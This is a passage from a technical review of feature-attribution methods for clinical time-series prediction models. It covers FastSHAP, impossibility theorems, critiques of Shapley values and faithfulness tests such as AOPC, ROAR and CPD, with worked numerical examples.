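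Both answers are correct Shapley values, each for its own set of players. For a carried-forward result, grouping is faster and also keeps the score from depending on how many cells the grid uses. Integrated Gradients doesn't have this ambiguity, because a group's score is the sum of its cells' scores. It gives each cell in x₁·x₂·x₃ a score of 8, so cells 1 and 2 together score 16.

### Training a network to explain

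FastSHAP moves most of the work into training. Jethani and colleagues train a second network, the explainer, to output all the scores for a record in one forward pass. They don't need the true Shapley values for this. At each training step, they draw a record x and a random set S of inputs, and adjust the explainer to reduce

[ v(S) − v(∅) − Σ_{i in S} φ_i(x) ]²

Here φ_i(x) is the explainer's score for input i, and v(∅) is the output when no inputs are known. KernelSHAP minimises the same error, but it starts afresh for each record, while the explainer is trained on all of them. Any remaining gap in completeness can be divided equally among the inputs.

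The benefit depends on how many explanations are needed and on the alternative. These are the times for 1,000 images, in minutes:

| | Training, CIFAR-10 | Explaining, CIFAR-10 | Training, Imagenette | Explaining, Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 694 | 0.04 | 146 | 0.04 |
| KernelSHAP | none | 454 | none | 1,090 |
| Integrated Gradients | none | 0.91 | none | 0.92 |

FastSHAP trains an explainer model before it explains any predictions. On CIFAR-10, its total compute time, including that training, falls below KernelSHAP's after about 1,500 images, but it takes about 800,000 images to fall below that of Integrated Gradients. A hospital that retrains its risk model would also have to retrain the explainer.

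Jethani and colleagues tested FastSHAP on tables with up to 96 inputs and images divided into 196 regions, but not on patient sequences. An explainer for the full HiRID grid would need 465,696 outputs. By default, FastSHAP estimates the conditional version of Shapley values, which can give credit to measurements that the model never uses, though the analyst can choose another value function. The explainer may also be less accurate for unusual patients, and spreading the completeness gap across the inputs hides any such errors because it makes the total correct.

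### Run times on hospital data

In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured run times on MIMIC-IV records of diagnosis codes and laboratory results. They ran the methods on about 1,000 random samples per task and estimated the time for all 137,778 samples in the mortality task. KernelSHAP would take 300 hours and LIME 64 hours. They report that Integrated Gradients was 36% faster than LIME. If that means 36% less time, it would take about 41 hours. Gradient-weighted attention was about 15 times faster than Integrated Gradients, but it works only for models with attention layers.

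These times depend on the settings. Fan and colleagues used 50 steps for Integrated Gradients and 200 samples for LIME, but give no sample size for KernelSHAP. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough for Integrated Gradients. If run time is proportional to the number of steps, it would take about 16 hours with 20 steps and almost 250 hours with 300. LIME with 1,000 samples would take 320 hours, longer than the estimate for KernelSHAP. For records with more than 200 entries, 200 samples are too few for LIME's regression to determine a separate score for each entry without further assumptions.

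Gradient-weighted attention needs only one forward and one backward pass, so its speed advantage does not depend on such a setting. Based on the number of passes, it should be 50 times faster than Integrated Gradients with 50 steps. The measured speedup is only 15 times, perhaps because a graphics processor can handle many of the 50 points at once.

Fan and colleagues conclude that KernelSHAP and LIME are computationally infeasible for clinical time series, and they reject using smaller samples because both methods were already less faithful than Integrated Gradients. That conclusion is fair for auditing a whole patient population on one machine, but too strong for bedside use. Their 300 hours work out to about 8 seconds per prediction. At that speed, one machine could explain a new prediction every five minutes for each of 38 patients, though records with data at five-minute intervals would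 probably take much longer per prediction than theirs did.

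## Do the axioms make an attribution true to the model?

Integrated Gradients is practical to compute on long records and satisfies most of the axioms, so it is a natural default for clinical models. The axioms mostly concern how the scores divide a total, but a doctor is more likely to ask whether the predicted risk would fall if the patient's lactate fell. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that for many kinds of model, the scores of a complete and linear method can answer such questions no better than guessing.

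### Two models with the same score

Take two models with a single input, a baseline of 0 and a patient at x = 1:

f(x) = x

g(x) = 3x − 2x²

| x | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
| g(x) | 0 | 1 | 1.08 | 1 | 0.88 |

Both outputs rise by 1 between the baseline and the patient, so completeness gives x a score of 1 in both models. But a further small increase in x raises f and lowers g.

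Suppose an analyst must use only the score to predict whether the output will rise or fall from its current value. The score is the same for both models, so any rule based on it answers "rises" with the same probability p for both. The rule is right with probability p for f and 1 − p for g. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would if the analyst ignored the score and tossed a coin.

The theorem extends this to many inputs and to any question about the model's behaviour near the patient. It makes two assumptions besides the axioms. First, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the patient with any behaviour further away, a condition neural networks easily meet. Second, at least part of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood that the question concerns, so that the model's behaviour can change between the two.

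In models that add up a separate curve for each variable, completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b) together determine each variable's score from its own curve, so the example applies to every curve separately. Without sensitivity (b), a method could assign the first input its gradient and the second input the rest of the total. That method would be complete and linear, yet would reveal the first input's local effect exactly.

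The axioms rule out the plain gradient, even though it gives the correct answer for small changes. The gradient is 1 for f and −1 for g, so a small increase in the input raises f and lowers g.

### What a clinician may not infer

Lowering a feature's value can raise the predicted risk even when its score is positive. In g, lowering x from 1 to 0.9 raises the output from 1 to 1.08, and the output doesn't drop below 1 until x is below 0.5. If x were a drug dose, a doctor who reduced it slightly because of its positive score would see the predicted risk go up.

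A variable can also score 0 when the model uses it. Suppose a model's logit includes the term ((p − 85)/10)², where p is the mean arterial pressure in mmHg, so that the predicted risk is lowest at 85. If the baseline is 78 and the patient's pressure is 92, the term is 0.49 at both and the pressure scores 0. A rise from 92 to 105 would add 3.51 to the logit.

Neither kind of score gives information about the patient's physiology. Treatments are the clearest case, because doctors give many of them only to the sickest patients. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 200 are in severe shock. All 200 receive noradrenaline, which raises blood pressure, and 40% of them die. Without the drug, 60% would have died. The other 800 patients don't receive it, and 5% of them die.

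A model that sees only the drug code predicts a 40% risk of death for treated patients and 5% for untreated ones. With an untreated baseline, the drug scores +35 percentage points. The score is faithful because deleting the code lowers the prediction to 5%. But withholding the drug from a patient in shock would raise the risk of death by 20 points. A better attribution method can't correct this mismatch, because the training data contain no patients in severe shock who went without the drug.

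### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested attributions on trained neural networks. The tasks included recourse, finding a change to the input that would move the prediction in a desired direction, and detecting spurious features, inputs the model depends on but shouldn't. Integrated Gradients and SHAP often did little better than guessing. These results matter because the theorem alone doesn't show whether ordinary training produces models shaped like g.

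Their alternative is to define the question precisely and then run the model on altered inputs. For example, an analyst can test how the prediction responds to lactate by entering twenty lactate values and plotting the outputs, which takes twenty forward passes. Trying ten values for each of the 231 variables in the HiRID grid takes 2,310 passes, or about two seconds at a millisecond each. For questions about several variables together, the analyst can sample altered records at random. If 5% of the nearby records show the behaviour in question, there is only a 0.6% chance that 100 random samples include none of them.

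Direct queries also have limits. The analyst has to decide what happens to the mask and to carried-forward copies when a value changes, and the altered record may be unlike any real patient's. Finding rare combinations of many variables can take a very large number of queries. The analyst also has to choose what to query, and an attribution map can suggest which of thousands of entries are worth testing. It therefore seems sensible to use attributions to choose candidates and queries to check them.

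### How much does the theorem rule out?

The theorem describes the worst case. Misleading pairs of models exist, but a particular sepsis model may respond to lactate much as f responds to x. Bilodeau and colleagues also give an average-case result, but an average requires a distribution over models, and nobody knows the distribution of the risk models that hospitals train.

In some narrower classes of model, the score does show how the output responds to changes in a variable. In a linear model, the score divided by the variable's distance from the baseline is the slope, so it predicts the effect of any change. The same holds for the logit of a logistic regression. If a model's output can only rise or only fall as a variable increases, the score shows the right direction, although the output may already have levelled off. Restricting the model to be additive is not enough, since f and g are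 both additive.

For other smooth models, the risk of a misleading score depends on curvature. If the slope of a one-input model changes by at most L per unit of x, the slope at the patient's value differs from the average slope since the baseline by at most

L · |x − x′| / 2

For g, L is 4 and the distance is 1, so the two slopes can differ by up to 2. They differ by exactly 2, since the average slope is 1 and the slope at the patient is −1. A baseline close to the patient therefore makes the scores more informative about small changes.

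Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove a related result for many inputs. If a method satisfies completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b), its scores equal the gradient times the difference from the baseline, plus a remainder. They show that the model's curvature bounds this remainder for methods whose scores change only slightly when the model does. They conclude that the axioms push all such methods towards gradient times input. For g, however, the gradient part is −1 and the remainder is 2, so the remainder determines the sign. Their bound also grows in proportion to the number of inputs, so it guarantees little for a grid with hundreds of thousands of cells.

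*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It also reports a positive result for scores assigned to groups of features. Such scores suit patient records, where one blood test can fill dozens of cells.

The other reply is that an attribution score explains only why this output is higher than the baseline's. Moving x from 0 to 1 raises g by 1, and x is the only input, so a score of 1 is correct. In that sense the theorem doesn't prove any score false, but it does show that people can't use the scores to predict what the model would do next. That is a serious restriction if they use a heatmap to decide what to treat.

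### When the deciding input scores zero

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) make a separate criticism of Shapley values in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*. They argue that irrelevant inputs should score zero and should never outrank relevant ones. An input is relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of inputs whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever the other inputs are.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two inputs:

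| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |

For a patient with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, the value of x₁ guarantees an output of 1, so x₂ is irrelevant. If all four input combinations are equally likely, the average output is 0.75. Revealing x₁ first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, while revealing it after x₂ lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1. These effects cancel, so x₁ scores 0 and x₂ is assigned the whole 0.25 difference between the patient's output and the average.

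These are exact Shapley values, so a larger sample would not help. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) stresses that this problem differs from earlier complaints, which mostly concerned the software. Huang and Marques-Silva also proved, in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), that irrelevant inputs can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables. Létoffé and colleagues describe continuous models where the same problem occurs.

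*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) measured how often this happens in a published decision tree for diagnosing meningitis. In 151 of the 768 possible combinations of the tree's nine inputs (19.7%), an irrelevant input had a larger absolute score than a relevant one. In five classifiers built from public datasets, the share ranged from 11.5% to 33.3%. Because the 19.7% is a share of possible combinations rather than of actual patients, it doesn't measure how often the scores would misrank a patient's inputs in practice.

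In one of these cases, the patient is over five, lives in a rural area, and has neither vomiting nor petechiae (small spots of bleeding under the skin). Age together with either the rural area or the absence of vomiting guarantees the tree's prediction, so petechiae are irrelevant. Their absence still scores −0.14, about three times the size of the scores for vomiting and area. In other cases, petechiae alone guarantee the same prediction, so it makes sense that their absence counts against it. The two measures disagree because the Shapley value includes evidence for and against the prediction, while relevance depends only on which features can guarantee it.

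*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* considers the objection that these are just two different measures of importance. It replies that no reasonable meaning of importance could give zero to the input that decides the prediction. It also quotes an early paper on Shapley explanations, which said that any feature with "no influence on the prediction" would get a contribution of zero. But the axiom behind this claim covers only inputs that the model never uses. In the table above, x₂ changes the output whenever x₁ is 0, so the axiom allows it a nonzero score.

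Splitting the scores by baseline makes the zero for x₁ easier to understand. With each of the four combinations as the baseline in turn, the Shapley values are:

| Baseline (x₁, x₂) | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | −0.5 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 0.25 |

The first input raises the output relative to one baseline and lowers it relative to another. These effects average to zero, so the critics are right that the average misleads anyone who reads zero as "unused". Analysts who average over many background patients could report the spread of each score as well as its mean. Using a single baseline doesn't solve the problem either, because x₂ still outranks x₁ at (0, 0). *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* mentions initial experiments in which baselines caused even more misrankings.

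### A corrected Shapley value

The critics' solution keeps Shapley's formula but changes the value function, setting v(S) to 1 if the inputs in S guarantee the prediction and to 0 otherwise. In the example, x₁ then scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. For a numerical output, Létoffé and colleagues count the prediction as unchanged if it stays within a chosen tolerance δ.

This correction works well for small decision trees but less well for a risk model with thousands of inputs. In the toy model a·b² at (2, 3), with a small tolerance, neither input alone guarantees an output near 18, so each scores 0.5. If a clinical network's prediction is guaranteed only when every cell is fixed, all cells likewise get the same score. The corrected scores are also never negative, so they can't show which findings lower the risk.

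Checking every possible record is too slow for complex models, so the critics' software, nuSHAP, checks only a sample. Létoffé and colleagues compared its rankings with SHAP's on eleven datasets, using an overlap score from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to the top few inputs. The average overlap ranged from 0.0 for handwritten digits to 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers. They describe this as "essentially no correlation", which is too strong for the smaller datasets. We also can't tell from low overlap which ranking is more useful, because the two methods measure different things.

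*Shapley Revisited* (2025), which studies similar scores for database queries, agrees that other Shapley-based measures could avoid the problem. It also points out that deciding whether an input is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classes of classifier, meaning no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case. A measure that gives zero to exactly the irrelevant inputs would show which inputs are relevant, so computing it must be at least as hard.

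### Building attribution from simpler functions

Taimeskhanov and Garreau respond to the problems with the axioms by keeping only linearity. They first assign scores to indicator functions, which output 1 inside a box of input values and 0 outside it. With two inputs scaled from 0 to 1, the score for x₁ is the width of the box in x₂ if the patient's x₁ lies within the box's range for x₁, and zero otherwise. If the box covers nearly every value of x₂, almost any patient meets the condition on x₂, so the condition on x₁ deserves most of the credit.

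They then approximate the model with many small boxes, each multiplied by the model's output there. Linearity lets them add up the boxes' scores. As the boxes shrink, the score of x₁ approaches the model's average output when x₁ keeps the patient's value and x₂ ranges evenly over all its values. This is an existing method called partial dependence.

On the toy model, with a scaled from the range 0–2 and b from 0–3, the scores are 6 and 9. They total 15, not 18, because the method no longer requires completeness. It also does not satisfy sensitivity (b), which seriously weakens a claim of faithfulness. If the model's output were just a, the unused input b would score 1, the average of a over its range.

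This choice of starting scores doesn't distinguish f from g either, because with a single input the score is the output itself, which is 1 for both. Another possible starting score is the change in output when x falls by 0.1. This gives −0.1 for f and 0.08 for g, the same values as querying the model directly. The analyst must therefore choose the question at the start, when setting the scores for the boxes, and linearity extends that choice to the full model.

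### Signals that no single time point contains

Sometimes the units that receive scores don't match the feature the model uses. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity as waves, and a model may respond to their frequency. Because frequency is a property of a stretch of signal, scores for individual time points may not reveal that the model uses it.

Consider a model that measures the strength of a wave with two cycles in eight samples. It multiplies the record by a sine wave and a cosine wave of that frequency, adds up each set of products, and sums the squares of the two totals. Here are its Integrated Gradients scores for two records with a zero baseline:

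| Sample | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First record | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Score | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Same wave, shifted by one sample | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Score | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Shifting the wave doesn't change the model's output, which is 16 for both records, and both sets of scores add up to 16. But the shift moves the high scores to different samples. A reader would see from the scores that the peaks and troughs matter, but not that the model responds to their spacing.

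*Post-hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance in Time Series* tested Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, KernelSHAP and LIME on simulated series. The methods failed systematically when the class depended on a frequency or a trend rather than on a particular stretch of time. The networks were LSTMs and convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter along the whole series. Because the data were simulated, the features that determined the class were known, but the problem may be larger or smaller on real EEG recordings.

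Trends cause a similar problem in intensive-care grids. If a model uses the last lactate minus the first, and lactate rises from 2 to 4, the zero-baseline scores are 4 for the last value and −2 for the first. A reader of the map might conclude that the first result was reassuring, when the model responded to the rise.

The workshop paper suggests that redesigned versions of Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT could score such hidden features. One way is to convert the record into frequencies, treat their strengths as the inputs, and convert them back into a record before it enters the network. In the EEG example, Integrated Gradients then assigns all 16 points to the two-cycle frequency. These scores no longer show when the wave occurred, so finding the start of a seizure would require separate frequency scores for short windows of the recording.

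## How is faithfulness tested, and how far can the tests be trusted?

Researchers know which cells matter in a simulated series, but not which ones a hospital's risk model relies on. Most tests of faithfulness therefore remove the highest-scored cells from a record and run the model again. If the model relied on those cells, its prediction should change a lot.

### Removing inputs in order

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, give the usual formula. For N inputs and a removal order r,

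AOPC(r) = (1/N) · Σ_{k=1}^{N} [ F(x) − F(x without r₁, …, r_k) ]

AOPC stands for area over the perturbation curve, which plots the prediction against the number of removed inputs. Comprehensiveness is the AOPC when inputs are removed from highest-scored to lowest-scored, and a higher value is better. Sufficiency is the AOPC when the order is reversed, and a lower value is better. On long records, researchers usually remove a few fixed fractions, such as the top 10% and 20% of cells, rather than one cell at a time.

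Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can fail to distinguish between attributions, as the toy model f(a, b) = a·b² at (2, 3) shows. Replacing either input or both with zero lowers the output from 18 to 0, so both measures equal 18 for every possible attribution. Integrated Gradients (6 and 12), Shapley values (9 and 9), and an attribution of 18 and 0 therefore all get the same result.

When removed inputs are replaced with ones, the order of removal changes the AOPC. Removing a first takes the output from 18 to 9 and then to 1, for an AOPC of 13. Removing b first takes it from 18 to 2 and then to 1, for an AOPC of 16.5. Integrated Gradients (4.33 for a and 12.67 for b) and Shapley values (5 and 12) both rank b first, so they tie again, because comprehensiveness depends only on the ranking of the inputs, not on the sizes of their scores.

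In *InterpretTime*, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022) tried to test the sizes of the attributions too. They plotted the fall in the model's output against the share of relevance removed and expected a straight line. None of their six methods followed it closely, and the two with the best rankings overshot it most. Overshooting isn't necessarily a fault. In the toy model with zeros as replacements, Integrated Gradients gives b two-thirds of the total relevance, but removing b causes the full drop in output.

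### Retraining the model or scrambling it

A record with missing pieces may be unlike anything in the network's training data, and the prediction can fall for that reason alone. Hooker and others proposed ROAR (remove and retrain), which avoids this problem by removing the top-scored inputs from both the training and the test data and training a new model on what is left. They then measure how much accuracy the new model loses.

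Turbé and colleagues object that the new model doesn't show which inputs the old one used. The earlier model used haemoglobin and ignored the closely related haematocrit, so a faithful attribution ranks haemoglobin first. When haemoglobin is removed, the new model learns to use haematocrit and loses almost no accuracy, so the faithful attribution fails the test. ROAR therefore measures the redundancy of the data as much as the faithfulness of the scores, a limit that its inventors acknowledged. It also requires a lot of computation, since comparing six methods at five fractions takes 30 rounds of training.

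Sanity checks scramble the model instead. Adebayo and others replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, or trained it on random labels, and measured how much the attributions changed. An attribution map that stays the same can't explain what the network learned. Some methods whose maps looked attractive to experts failed this test. Passing is weak evidence of faithfulness, however. Gradient times input, for example, responds to any change in the model's slopes but doesn't satisfy completeness.

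### Synthetic series with known answers

Another approach is to generate the data, so that the informative cells are known. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, made 70 such datasets, with 50 variables and 50 time steps per record. In most, they made a block of cells informative by adding a constant to it for one class and subtracting the same constant for the other. They trained LSTMs, transformers and convolutional networks, and reported results for models with over 95% accuracy. For each attribution map, they measured precision (how much of the highlighted area was informative) and recall (how much of the informative area was highlighted).

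The methods usually found the right time steps but then highlighted nearly every variable within them. For LSTMs, removing the top-scored cells did not have a clearly different effect from removing random ones. Ismail and colleagues proposed scoring time steps and variables separately. Their procedure masks one time step at a time and records how much the whole attribution map changes. For the steps with large changes, it does the same for each variable, then multiplies the two results. On a convolutional network, this raised the combined precision and recall score of the plain gradient from 0.331 to 0.399 when the block stayed in the middle, and from 0.225 to 0.335 when it moved. The procedure requires a new attribution map for every step and variable it masks.

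Their two kinds of test also disagreed. In most cases, the methods whose top cells caused the steepest fall in accuracy had the lowest precision and recall. Either test could be wrong, because a network doesn't have to use every informative cell. When a block repeats the same signal hundreds of times, the network may need only a small part of it, and an attribution that highlights only this part is faithful but has low recall. Turbé and colleagues add that a network could classify such records from a simple average, without using the order of events.

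They built their own time series from chaotic dynamical systems and scored the methods by removing inputs and measuring how far the model's output fell. The table gives the area under the curve of that fall, averaged over three datasets. Higher is better.

| Method | Convolutional network | Bidirectional LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
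| DeepLIFT | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Plain gradient | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Random scores | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.30 |

Shapley value sampling, which averages over random feature orders, is at or near the top for every network, while KernelSHAP barely beats random scores. Both methods estimate Shapley values, so the theory behind those values can't explain the gap. A more likely cause is that KernelSHAP had too few samples for series this long, so its low score applies only to that algorithm at the setting tested.

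The same study compared the maps with an "expert" who knew which stretches were pure noise. For the LSTM, the plain gradient agreed best with this expert, although it scored well below Shapley value sampling in the removal test. Even with synthetic data, a plausible map may still be unfaithful, because the expert knows where the information is but not which part of it the network uses. These tests from 2020 and 2022 are now mainly of historical interest, but the approach is still used, and *xaitimesynth* (2026) provides a Python package for it.

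### The replacement value changes the ranking

When a test removes a cell from the input, it has to put another value in its place. *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation* (Šimić, Veas and Sabol, 2025) shows that the choice of value affects which attribution method scores best. The study applied 23 replacement rules, including zeros, averages, random noise, interpolation and copies of neighbouring stretches, to 12 attribution methods, one of them random, and five types of network. Each of the five datasets had a single variable, such as an engine sensor or a fetal heart signal.

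A bad rule can push the predicted probability from 1 to 0 after one or two removals, whichever cells go first. Every method then gets an excellent comprehensiveness score, and so do random scores. Šimić and colleagues therefore compare two removal orders. Let M_i be the prediction at step i when the highest-scored cells go first, and L_i the prediction when the lowest-scored go first. For n steps, they compute

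DDS = Σ_i (L_i − M_i) · ((n − i + 1)/n)³

and divide it by its largest possible value. The cube gives early removals the most weight. If the replacement rule wrecks the prediction in both orders, L_i and M_i are almost equal and the result is close to zero.

A second number, PES, measures consistency. It is the share of records with a positive DDS minus the share with a negative one. The Consistency-Magnitude Index (CMI) is the harmonic mean of the two:

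CMI = 2 / (1/|DDS| + 1/|PES|)

If the average DDS is 0.3, and DDS is positive for 80% of records and negative for 20%, PES is 0.6 and CMI is 0.4. When DDS and PES have opposite signs, CMI is set to zero. Because the formula drops the signs, a method that consistently ranks the cells backwards also gets a high CMI. Šimić and colleagues argue that an analyst can reverse such a ranking, but this requires checking the sign of DDS as well as CMI.

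The index was checked on an untrained network, in which no cell should matter more than another. The highest CMI was 0.006, compared with 0.451 for the trained network.

Their worked example shows how a ranking can change with the replacement rule. (Feature ablation is another name for occlusion, and Guided Grad-CAM is a method for convolutional networks.)

| Method | CMI with random noise | CMI with the series average |
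|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 0.049 | 0.310 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.045 | 0.451 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.041 | 0.425 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.025 | 0.161 |

Feature ablation ranks first under the noise rule and third under the averages rule. To combine the two rankings, Šimić and colleagues weight each rule by the square of its best CMI. The averages rule then counts more than 80 times as much as the noise rule, and Integrated Gradients ranks first overall.

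In the full experiments, no replacement rule was best in every case. The best rule differed between classes within one dataset, and it also differed between networks. On one set of fetal heart signals, copying the preceding stretch worked best for one convolutional network, while inserting zeros worked best for another that was almost equally accurate. The two networks probably relied on different features of the same signal. A realistic replacement is therefore not enough, because it also has to erase whatever feature the network relies on.

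Weighting the rules by their best CMI is partly circular because it treats a rule as good if some method scores well under it. A rule that happens to suit one of the competing methods therefore gets extra influence. The test conditions also differed from intensive care. The index works only for classifiers, and nearly all the series had one variable and no gaps. In the one example with several variables, a wrist accelerometer that recorded epileptic seizures, gradient times input ranked first, although it wasn't among the leaders overall. A clinical grid also requires a choice about how to handle the mask and the carried-forward copies, and in the earlier lactate example that choice changed the credit tenfold.

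### Opposite effects cancel

Removing many cells at once can hide their effects. Suppose a patient's predicted risk is 50%, and removing each of four findings changes it by a fixed amount, in percentage points:

| Finding | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change when removed | −30 | +30 | −10 | −10 |

A method that ranks findings by the size of their effect puts A and B first. Removing both leaves the risk at 50%, so the method appears to fail the test. Removing C and D lowers the risk by 20 points, so a method that puts them first scores better, even though it missed the two strongest findings.

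*TIMING* proposes adding up the changes along the way:

CPD = Σ_{k=0}^{K−1} ‖ F(x_k) − F(x_{k+1}) ‖₁

Here x_k is the record after removing the k cells with the largest absolute scores, and F gives the probabilities of all classes. The changes for A and B now total 60 points, compared with 20 for C and D. With two classes, the formula counts each change twice, once for each probability. A companion measure, CPP, removes the lowest-scored cells first, and lower values are better.

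The *TIMING* study applied both kinds of test to a GRU that used 48 hours of MIMIC-III data to predict death. The data covered 32 variables and 22,988 admissions. Extrmask and ContraLSP are methods that learn which cells to mask. The comprehensiveness column shows how many percentage points the predicted probability fell after 20% of the cells were removed.

| Method | CPD, first 50 cells | Comprehensiveness |
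|---|---|---|
| TIMING | 0.366 | 0.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.342 | 0.1 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.327 | 0.6 |
| Extrmask | 0.204 | 23.4 |
| Occlusion | 0.016 | −0.3 |
| ContraLSP | 0.013 | 12.7 |

Extrmask ranks first by a wide margin on comprehensiveness but fourth on CPD, while ContraLSP drops from second to last. This is probably because both tend to give a score of zero to cells that count against the prediction, so the cells they remove all support it.

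An experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers removed the 10% of cells with the highest absolute Integrated Gradients scores, the model kept 97.4% of its predictions. When they sorted the same scores by signed value and removed the most positive cells first, it kept only 85.5%, less than the 93.0% it kept with Extrmask.

Cancellation matters less when the question has a direction. A doctor who asks which findings raised the risk needs them ranked by signed attribution. Comprehensiveness is a reasonable test for that question if every method in the comparison ranks findings this way.

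A method can also inflate CPD by alternating between positive and negative cells, as *TIMING* acknowledges. Suppose four cells contribute +2, +2, −2 and −2 to a logit of 0, so the risk is 50%. Removing the two positive cells first lowers the risk to 12% and then to 2%, where the sigmoid is nearly flat, and the absolute changes over all four removals total 0.96. Alternating the signs moves the risk back and forth between 50% and 12%, and the absolute changes total 1.52. Both orders are allowed because all four cells have the same absolute score. *TIMING* therefore asks analysts not to use signs to order the removals.

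The attribution method in *TIMING* changes the path of Integrated Gradients. At each point of the path, it keeps random segments of the record at their real values while the rest scales up from zero. A cell's score uses only the points at which that cell was scaling. This keeps the intermediate records closer to the patient's own and takes about as much computation as ordinary Integrated Gradients, but the method does not satisfy completeness. In the toy model, suppose each input's partner keeps its real value half the time. The score of a is then 12, the average of 6 and 18, and the score of b is 15, the average of 12 and 18. They total 27 instead of 18.

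TIMING improves only slightly on Integrated Gradients on the mortality task. CPD rises from 0.342 to 0.366 when zeros replace the removed cells and from 0.172 to 0.177 when averages do, with standard errors of 0.021 and 0.011 respectively. When the researchers replaced 10% of the cells with averages, GradientSHAP tied with TIMING at 0.250. The gain was much larger on simulated boiler faults, where CPD rose from 0.75 to 1.58 with zeros. For clinical data, the evidence that plain Integrated Gradients outperforms the mask-learning methods on CPD is stronger than the evidence that TIMING outperforms Integrated Gradients.

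### Scores from different models are not comparable

Researchers also use comprehensiveness to argue that one model is easier to explain than another. Edin and colleagues show why this fails, using two linear models with four inputs, all equal to 1:

F₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

F₂ = 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

F₁ and F₂ both output 1, and the correct attribution scores are their coefficients. Removing the inputs of F₁ one at a time, from the highest score down, lowers the output by a cumulative 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1. These drops average 0.75, which is the comprehensiveness of F₁. The comprehensiveness of F₂ is 0.90. Both attributions are perfect, but F₂ scores higher because its output is concentrated in one input. F₂ also does better on sufficiency, where lower is better, with 0.35 against 0.50 for F₁.

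Interactions between inputs also change the limits. If either of two inputs is enough to keep the output up, removing the first has no effect, which limits comprehensiveness however good the ranking is. If the model needs both, removing one eliminates their whole joint effect. On one set of short restaurant and business reviews, the highest achievable AOPC averaged about 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 is excellent for the first model but poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading machine-learning venues that had compared AOPC across models.

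Their repair rescales each score between the lowest and highest AOPC that any removal order achieves for that model and input:

NAOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The correct attributions for F₁ and F₂ now both score 1 on comprehensiveness. In the toy model with zeros as replacements, the highest and lowest values are both 18, so NAOPC is 0/0. This undefined result at least makes it obvious that the test provides no information about this prediction.

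Finding the limits exactly means trying every order, and 12 inputs have 479 million possible orders. Edin and colleagues approximate the limits with beam search, which builds up the orders one input at a time and keeps only the best few at each step. If an analyst treats each of the 231 HiRID variables as one input and keeps five orders at each step, the search takes about 270,000 forward passes, or four and a half minutes per patient at a millisecond per pass. Five may be too few, since one set of news articles needed 1,000.

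Normalisation doesn't solve the problem of unnatural records and could make it worse. The search for the highest AOPC selects the removals that lower the prediction most, and those may produce the most unnatural records.

### Methods that resemble the test

Occlusion scores each cell by how much the prediction drops when that cell is replaced, which is also what the first step of a comprehensiveness test measures. If both use the same replacement value, no other method can beat occlusion at that step. Occlusion can lose this advantage at later steps, because it scores interchangeable inputs at zero and the test may therefore remove them last.

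This complicates the main result of Šimić and colleagues, who recommend feature ablation as the most faithful method overall. By default, the software's version of feature ablation replaces values with zeros, and zeros and averages are among the replacement rules that counted most in their rankings. This overlap probably does not fully explain the result, since feature ablation also ranked first on the fetal heart signals, where copying neighbouring stretches suited one of the networks better than zeros. But the comparison would be fairer without the matching rules.

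Methods that learn masks may have a similar advantage, because they search for cells whose masking affects the prediction. This advantage and cancellation could both contribute to Extrmask's lead in comprehensiveness. The simplest safeguard is to test each method with replacement rules it doesn't use, and to add a test that involves no deletion, such as the one Poerner and colleagues used for LSTMs, which was based on mixed newsgroup posts.

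### Random controls, several rules and uncertainty

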